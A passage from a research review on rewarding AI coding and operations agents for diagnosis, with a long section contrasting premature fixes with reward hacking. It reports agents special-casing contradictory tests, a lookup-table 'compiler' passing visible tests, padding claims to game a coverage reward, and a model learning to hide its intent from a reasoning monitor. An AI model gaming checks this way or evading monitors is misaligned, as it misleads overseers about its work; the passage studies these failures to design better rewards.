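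A simpler option is to penalise repetition. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount from the reward when an observation exactly matches one the agent has already seen. This would penalise an agent for reading the same log twice, but not for printing the log again with a new timestamp. It would also give the same score for running a decisive test as for opening an irrelevant file, if neither output had appeared before.

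*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) notes that the expected gain can't be negative for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, but that language models often don't. Even a perfect reasoner can have a negative gain from one result, since sound evidence sometimes supports the wrong conclusion.

### Why rewards for progress aren't enough

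Rewards for intermediate steps can change what an agent tries to achieve. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of extra reward that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. Each state of an investigation gets a number, its potential, written Φ. A step from state *s* to state *s*′ earns

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

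Suppose the potential is the number of causes the agent has ruled out, and γ is 1. Ruling out two causes then earns 2 points, and rereading a log earns none. Over a whole run, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the extra rewards sum to the final potential minus the starting one. All runs on a task start in the same state, and the method sets the potential to zero once the agent submits its work, so this sum is the same for every run. The extra rewards therefore don't change which behavior is best.

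Suppose two agents both restore the missing index and earn 1 for a working shop. The first acts on a hunch and gets no extra reward. The second earns 3 more for ruling out three causes, then loses that 3 when it submits, so both finish with 1.

Shaping can speed up learning by showing early on which steps make progress, but it can't make a diagnosed repair worth more than a guess with the same final reward. The usual form of GRPO gives a whole attempt one score. Shaping wouldn't speed up learning there, because it adds the same constant to every attempt's score, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. To speed up learning, shaping needs a training method that credits steps separately.

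*CIGPO* credits each turn separately, and its reward is also a difference between two states. But it never subtracts the gains afterward, and it gives no turn credit for later turns, so the guarantee doesn't apply. *CIGPO* may teach the model to prefer informative turns for their own sake, which may be what a designer wants.

The final reward therefore has to change if training is to favour diagnosis. In an invented example, a guess repairs the system half the time. Investigating first raises the success rate to 60%, but training subtracts 0.15 from the reward for the extra steps.

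| Final reward | Guess at once | Investigate first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a working repair | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The same, plus 0.2 if evidence supports the diagnosis | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The second row assumes that every repair made after an investigation has a supported diagnosis, and that no guessed repair does. Without the penalty for extra steps, investigation would already be the better choice under the first reward. That may be why rewarding only correct answers reduced unsupported ones in *DataTrace*. A bonus for supported diagnoses should still allow an agent to roll back a release before it has a diagnosis, as long as it finds the fault afterwards.

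### Two proposals

The following two rewards are proposals, not methods that anyone has shown to work on these agents.

The first would reward predictions. Models in the gene experiment could pick out decisive results once they knew what each cause predicted, but were poor at working out the predictions themselves. Before each test, an agent could therefore state how likely each result would be under each candidate cause. In training, the software knows which fault is real, and could pay

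log₂(probability of the result under the true cause ÷ average probability under all the causes)

The average weights each cause by its current probability, which the software updates by Bayes' rule after every test.

In the example of the failed checkouts, the true cause is the missing index, and the agent plans to run the query alone. It gives "slow" a probability of 90% if the index is missing and 10% under each of the other three causes, so the average is 30%. If the query is slow, the reward is log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 1.58 bits. An agent that gave 90% under every cause would receive no reward, because its predictions wouldn't distinguish the causes. An agent that reversed the predictions, giving 10% for the missing index and 90% for the rest, would lose about 2.8 bits.

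Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the rise in the true cause's log probability. Unlike shaping rewards, they would remain part of the agent's final reward. If the starting probabilities are fixed, an agent can't expect to gain by stating predictions it doesn't believe. This is difficult in practice because the list of possible causes must include the true one, and the agent must sort possible outputs into categories such as "slow" and "fast" before it runs the command.

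The second proposal is to train on three versions of the same task.

| State of the code | Response with the highest reward |
|---|---|
| Faulty | Identify the fault and repair it |
| Partly fixed | Identify what is still broken and repair only that |
| Sound | Change nothing, and show that the reported failure no longer occurs |

Training only on cases where the code is already sound could teach an agent to abstain too readily. In FixedBench, models that were allowed to abstain were more likely to leave partly fixed code unchanged. If training included all three versions of the code, each with the same bug report, the agent would have to examine the code to know which response to give.

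Sun and colleagues' experience suggests that including sound cases may not be enough. A penalty for false alarms could help, because an agent would need to be surer before naming a cause, just as a penalty for editing sound code raises the threshold for editing. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) applies a related idea to questions, with a bonus for asking that depends on whether the user's request was ambiguous.

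### What has been tried on software

| Reward | Use on coding or operations agents |
|---|---|
| Correct final diagnosis | *ORACL*, on cloud applications |
| Correct diagnosis with evidence | *DataTrace*, on data-processing systems |
| State machine that tracks the evidence | None found |
| Outcome plus agreement with experts' choice of evidence | None found |
| Reward learned from ranked runs | Yang and colleagues, to guide an operations agent without retraining its language model |
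| Tests that separate right patches from wrong ones | Tao and colleagues, on coding agents |
| Information gain | None found for diagnosing software faults |
| Potential-based shaping towards a diagnosis | None found |
| Predictions made before each test | None found |
| Sound cases in training | Zhan and colleagues, on short programs |
| Partly fixed cases in training | None found |

Software is well suited to this kind of training because developers can plant faults and rerun the same system repeatedly. Sun and colleagues name software operations as a natural next use of their method. A direct test would be to train two identical coding agents, rewarding one only for passing tests and the other for passing tests and giving a diagnosis supported by evidence, then compare how often each edits code that is already correct.

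## How does premature fixing differ from reward hacking?

A patch that passes the tests but leaves the fault in place may be an honest mistake or an attempt to satisfy the tests, and it's often impossible to tell which from the patch alone. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example from SymPy, a Python algebra library. Creating the point (1, 2) with the "evaluate" setting off failed with an error about imaginary coordinates. SymPy checked for these using a function that extracts a number's imaginary part, but with the setting off, Python treated the function's result as true for every number. The developers changed the check to raise the error only when the imaginary part is definitely not zero. CodeStory, an AI repair tool, made the program skip the check whenever the setting was off. This removed the error and passed SWE-bench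 Verified's tests, but SymPy would then accept imaginary coordinates.

CodeStory may have wrongly concluded that the check should never run with the setting off, or it may have taken the quickest way to stop the error, and the patch would be the same in either case.

### What the agent is tracking

A fix is premature because of how little evidence the agent has when it makes the change, whereas reward hacking concerns how the agent satisfies the check. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". Neither definition depends on the agent's intent, so a single patch can fit both.

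A more useful distinction is whether the agent responds to the fault or to the check on its fix. It responds to the fault if new evidence about the fault changes what it does while the check stays the same, and to the check if changing what the check accepts changes what it does while the fault stays the same. An agent that fixes prematurely by honest mistake is responding to the fault, but badly.

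Some cases are mixed, as when an agent starts by looking for the fault, runs out of ideas, and turns to getting the tests to pass. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes this kind of persistence as a precursor of reward hacking. Training can also turn one problem into the other. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates exploiting a reward during training from exploiting a flawed task description after release, but notes that the first may often cause the second. A model that was rewarded for quick edits in training may keep making them where there is no check. The test-only training that Zhan and colleagues studied had this effect. Their models edited more programs that were already correct, although those programs had no failing test and the edits could gain nothing from the check.

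Transcripts are limited evidence of an agent's intent, because the agent may not state its aim or may give a reason that had no influence on what it did. Its behaviour under different conditions is better evidence.

### Four situations that could tell them apart

The predictions below follow from the distinction by reasoning and are not experimental results.

| Situation | Agent that fixes prematurely | Agent that aims at the check |
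|---|---|---|
| Decisive evidence is free, for example already in the prompt | Usually repairs the right fault | Repairs it only if that is an easy way to pass |
| The check is visibly weak | Acts as it would under a strong check | Uses the weakness |
| A grader scores the diagnosis separately | Names the same wrong fault that it "repaired" | May name the real fault and still leave it in place |
| Someone asks whether the fault remains | Wrongly answers that it is gone | Admits that it remains, or conceals it |

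No row in the table is conclusive. An agent that uses evidence badly will stay wrong even when the evidence takes no effort to get, and an agent that hides a fault gives the same answer as one that is mistaken. An admission is more informative than a denial because an agent that believes its repair works knows of no fault to admit.

### Tests that contradict the task

The second and fourth rows come closest to experiments that researchers have run. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that no correct program could pass. The "one-off" version changed one expected answer. For example, a function that should count two numbers in a range had to return three. The "conflicting" version required two different results from the same call. The instructions told agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain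 if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had broken the instructions.

On tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On short, self-contained problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

The conflicting version is better evidence of reward hacking than the one-off version. In a one-off task, an agent might honestly decide that the test describes what the user wants more accurately than the text does. That explanation is impossible when the tests contradict each other. Some of the passing programs gave different answers to identical calls, which no misunderstanding of the task would explain.

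Zhong and colleagues then let agents flag a task for a human and stop. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the pass rates of two OpenAI models fell, GPT-5's from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate changed much less. An agent that believed its repair was correct would have no reason to flag the task, so GPT-5 probably recognised the conflict in most of these tasks. But the new instruction may itself have made the model look harder for errors in the tests.

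*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) repeated the LiveCodeBench experiment with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. None passed a conflicting task. Every pass came from a special case, meaning code that treats the input in the altered test differently from all other inputs.

After each run, Ghosh asked the model for a final report on what it had changed and why. In all 55 runs with a special case, including those in a pilot and under another prompt, the model disclosed it in the report. Sonnet and Opus had never mentioned it while working in their 52 such runs, mostly because they wrote no visible text. These reports fit the right-hand column of the table, since an agent that thought its program was correct would have had no special case to report. They are weaker evidence of what the model intended when it wrote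 the code, because it could reread the code before answering and the request asked for anything the user should know.

Sonnet special-cased 22 out of 60 tasks. Adding "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" to its instructions cut that number to 1, and adding "This session is recorded" instead cut it to 6. Neither sentence contains information about the programming problems, so Sonnet must have been able to avoid most of these special cases without understanding the problems any better. But a change in behavior after adding a sentence doesn't prove reward hacking. In FixedBench, where the bug was already gone, permission to make no change also prevented many needless edits.

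The number of consecutive failed test runs predicted special-casing no better than chance, which suggests that persistence is not the usual route to reward hacking. In 39 of the 55 runs with a special case, the model added it after one or more failed test runs. In the other 16, the model wrote it into its first version of the program, before running any test. Ghosh planned the analysis of consecutive failures after the experiment. The tasks were also short, and persistence may matter more in long ones.

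Labeling runs by the agent's actions alone can make them look worse than they are. In a pilot with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, Ghosh found nine runs in which the agent edited the contradictory test and declared the task done. Labeled this way, all nine would have counted as false claims of success, but in each one the agent disclosed the edit in its report, for example by describing it as correcting a typo in the test.

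### When one score mixes the two

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured reward hacking in agents that built 30 large programs, such as a database and a compiler. The tests the agents could see checked features one at a time, while hidden tests combined the same features. The "reward hacking gap" is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

In one run, an agent built a "compiler" that stored the expected outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. In another, an agent built a database with separate code for each kind of query. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the separate parts couldn't work together. Zhao and colleagues regard only the compiler as a deliberate exploit. They inspected the programs by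 hand and found that such exploits were rare and that most of the gap between visible and hidden test scores came from poor design or missed edge cases.

Weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench, as one would expect if the gap mostly reflects honest failures, whereas more capable models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks. Ability can't fully explain these differences, because Sonnet 5.5 special-cased far more often than either Opus 5.5 or Haiku 5.5.

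The compiler also shows how a check can select for hacking. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the attempts kept the lookup table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. Training on test results selects for higher scores in a similar way.

### Checks that accept wrong repairs

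A weak check rewards an honest mistake and a deliberate shortcut equally, and ordinary benchmarks do accept some wrong repairs. SWE-bench, for example, runs only the test files that developers changed along with their own repair. Wang and colleagues ran the projects' full test suites on patches from three tools, using only patches that had passed this check on SWE-bench Verified, and on average 7.8% of them failed.

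They then had a language model write tests that would pass with either the tool's patch or the developers' patch but fail with the other. These tests exposed different behaviour in 29.6% of the accepted patches. Such a patch can still be correct, but of the 77 that the researchers inspected, 28.6% were certainly incorrect. From these results, they estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong.

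Newer agents have the same problem. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

Human reviewers reject even more patches. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four project maintainers review 296 patches by AI agents. It estimates that the maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. METR adjusted this estimate for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had already merged. Some of their objections concerned style, so a rejected patch isn't necessarily a wrong repair.

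In operations work, the restart loop that clears 8 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems is an extreme case. The loop diagnoses nothing and has no aim, so it succeeds only because the check is weak. Clark and colleagues describe another difficulty, which is that some benchmarks create a symptom directly, for example by running a program that drops network traffic, and the only way to end the symptom is to stop that program. An agent that traces the lost traffic to the program and stops it has diagnosed the problem correctly, but it has also disabled the test.

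None of these rates measures intent. They do mean that training on such checks would reinforce some wrong repairs, whatever led to them.

### How an agent could game a reward for investigation

Training can reward the investigation as well as the repair, but agents can game that added reward too. Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026) describe this problem with their own method in *I²C-GRPO*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to investigate alerts about denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a service with traffic. At each step, the model asks a question about the evidence or gives a verdict.

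For each point in an investigation, several stronger models list the findings worth looking for and rank them by importance. During training, another model reads the agent's reasoning and its question and records which of those findings they target. With four findings, the weights are 16, 9, 4 and 1, and the reward is the total weight of the matched findings divided by 30. Training never runs the question, so the reward doesn't depend on what the question would have uncovered.

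An agent can therefore earn credit for asserting a finding without evidence. Suppose one agent asks a good question about the most important finding, while another asserts all four findings and six irrelevant ones.

| Agent | Reward for coverage | F1, if precision also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the top finding | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Asserts ten things, four of them on the list | 1.00 | 0.57 |

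The second column combines coverage with the share of the agent's claims that are on the list, using the same formula as PreciseCoder. Zloof and colleagues propose a penalty of this kind and a check on whether the evidence so far supports each claim. They did not record how many claims the model made during training, so the effect of this clear incentive is unknown. The reward was useful despite the flaw. On a separate set of alerts, the trained model wrongly flagged 4.9% of the harmless ones, compared with 16.4% for GPT-5-mini.

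The same paper has a clearer example of needless investigation. When the researchers removed the reward for findings, the model was left mainly with a bonus for asking questions. Its investigations grew from 3.7 steps to 4.5, the longest of any version with a recorded length. But its F1 score for the final verdicts fell from 0.87 to 0.31, below the 0.44 it would have scored by flagging every alert as an attack.

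An agent could also write a test that doesn't reproduce the bug. In a hypothetical example, its test for the empty export file fails only because it misspells a module name. The agent edits the export code, corrects the spelling, and reports that the test now passes. If the reward requires only a test that failed before the patch and passed afterwards, the agent would earn it.

An agent could also write its diagnosis after making the fix. For example, it might raise the checkout's time limit, then report that the limit had been too low and cite the working checkouts as evidence. But raising the limit would have made checkouts work again whichever of the candidate causes was the real one.

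### Countermeasures and their costs

The pairings below are also reasoning, although researchers have used several of the countermeasures.

| Way to game the reward | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading material that rules nothing out | Reward only evidence that separates the candidate causes, and only if the diagnosis is right | Someone must plant the fault and know its rivals |
| A reproduction that tests nothing | Run the final test on both the faulty code and a known repair | Many real bugs have no known repair yet |
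| A diagnosis written to suit a finished patch | Record the diagnosis before any permanent change | The repair waits, and the agent can still plan its patch first |
| Listing many causes | Subtract something for each wrong cause | Too high a penalty discourages an honest shortlist |
| Always reporting that nothing is wrong | Mix sound, faulty and partly fixed code, and require evidence for the report | More tasks to build, and an intermittent fault can look absent |

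SRE-Marathon enforces part of the third row. Tian and colleagues let agents read anything without penalty and restart a program at any time, but a riskier action, such as changing a feature setting, must cite an incident that the agent has already reported. This rule ensures that the report comes before the riskier action, without delaying simple mitigations such as restarts. However, an agent can still report a guess to unlock the action.

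The penalty for wrong causes needs some care. Suppose a right cause earns 1, each wrong one costs *d*, and four causes are equally likely. Naming any one of them is worth

¼ − ¾*d*

on average, which is positive as long as *d* is below one third. With no penalty, an agent that lists all four always collects the full reward. With *d* = 0.4, each unsupported name loses 0.05 on average, so an agent without evidence does best to name nothing. Once it has narrowed the field to two equally likely causes, each name is worth ½ − ½ × 0.4 = 0.3, and an honest shortlist of two still pays. SREGym's questions about scope serve a similar purpose.

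The last row matters because agents can overuse an option to stop, as they did with partly fixed code in FixedBench. In ImpossibleBench, however, the option to flag a task only slightly reduced performance on solvable tasks.

Designers can also set up tasks in ways that make cheating less likely. *SpecGuard* (2026) checks whether a task's description and tests conflict before any agent starts. It translates both into formal statements and, if they can't both hold, produces a computer-verifiable proof of the conflict. However, a mistranslated description could appear to conflict with tests that are correct. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from the agent reduced cheating to almost nothing but also lowered success on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved that success but didn't stop agents from writing code that special-cased the tests.

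An agent may also interfere with the grader. The general defence is to keep the tests and the record of the run where the agent can't change them, which takes extra engineering. A person or program must then read the record. In Ghosh's experiment, a language model identified all 55 special-cased runs, while fixed rules caught 27. The language model also flagged 5 of 202 successful runs on the unaltered tasks, with some reason in each case. In three of them, the agent had fitted its code to a test that accidentally contradicted the task, and in the other two it had tried to install extra software. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86 to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

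Adding such a monitor to the reward can also teach a model to hide its intent. Ghosh cites work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of hack, compared with 60% for one that saw only actions and outputs. After too much training against the monitor, the model hid its intent and kept hacking. It is therefore probably safer to use a monitor's findings to repair the tasks and checks than to add them to the reward.
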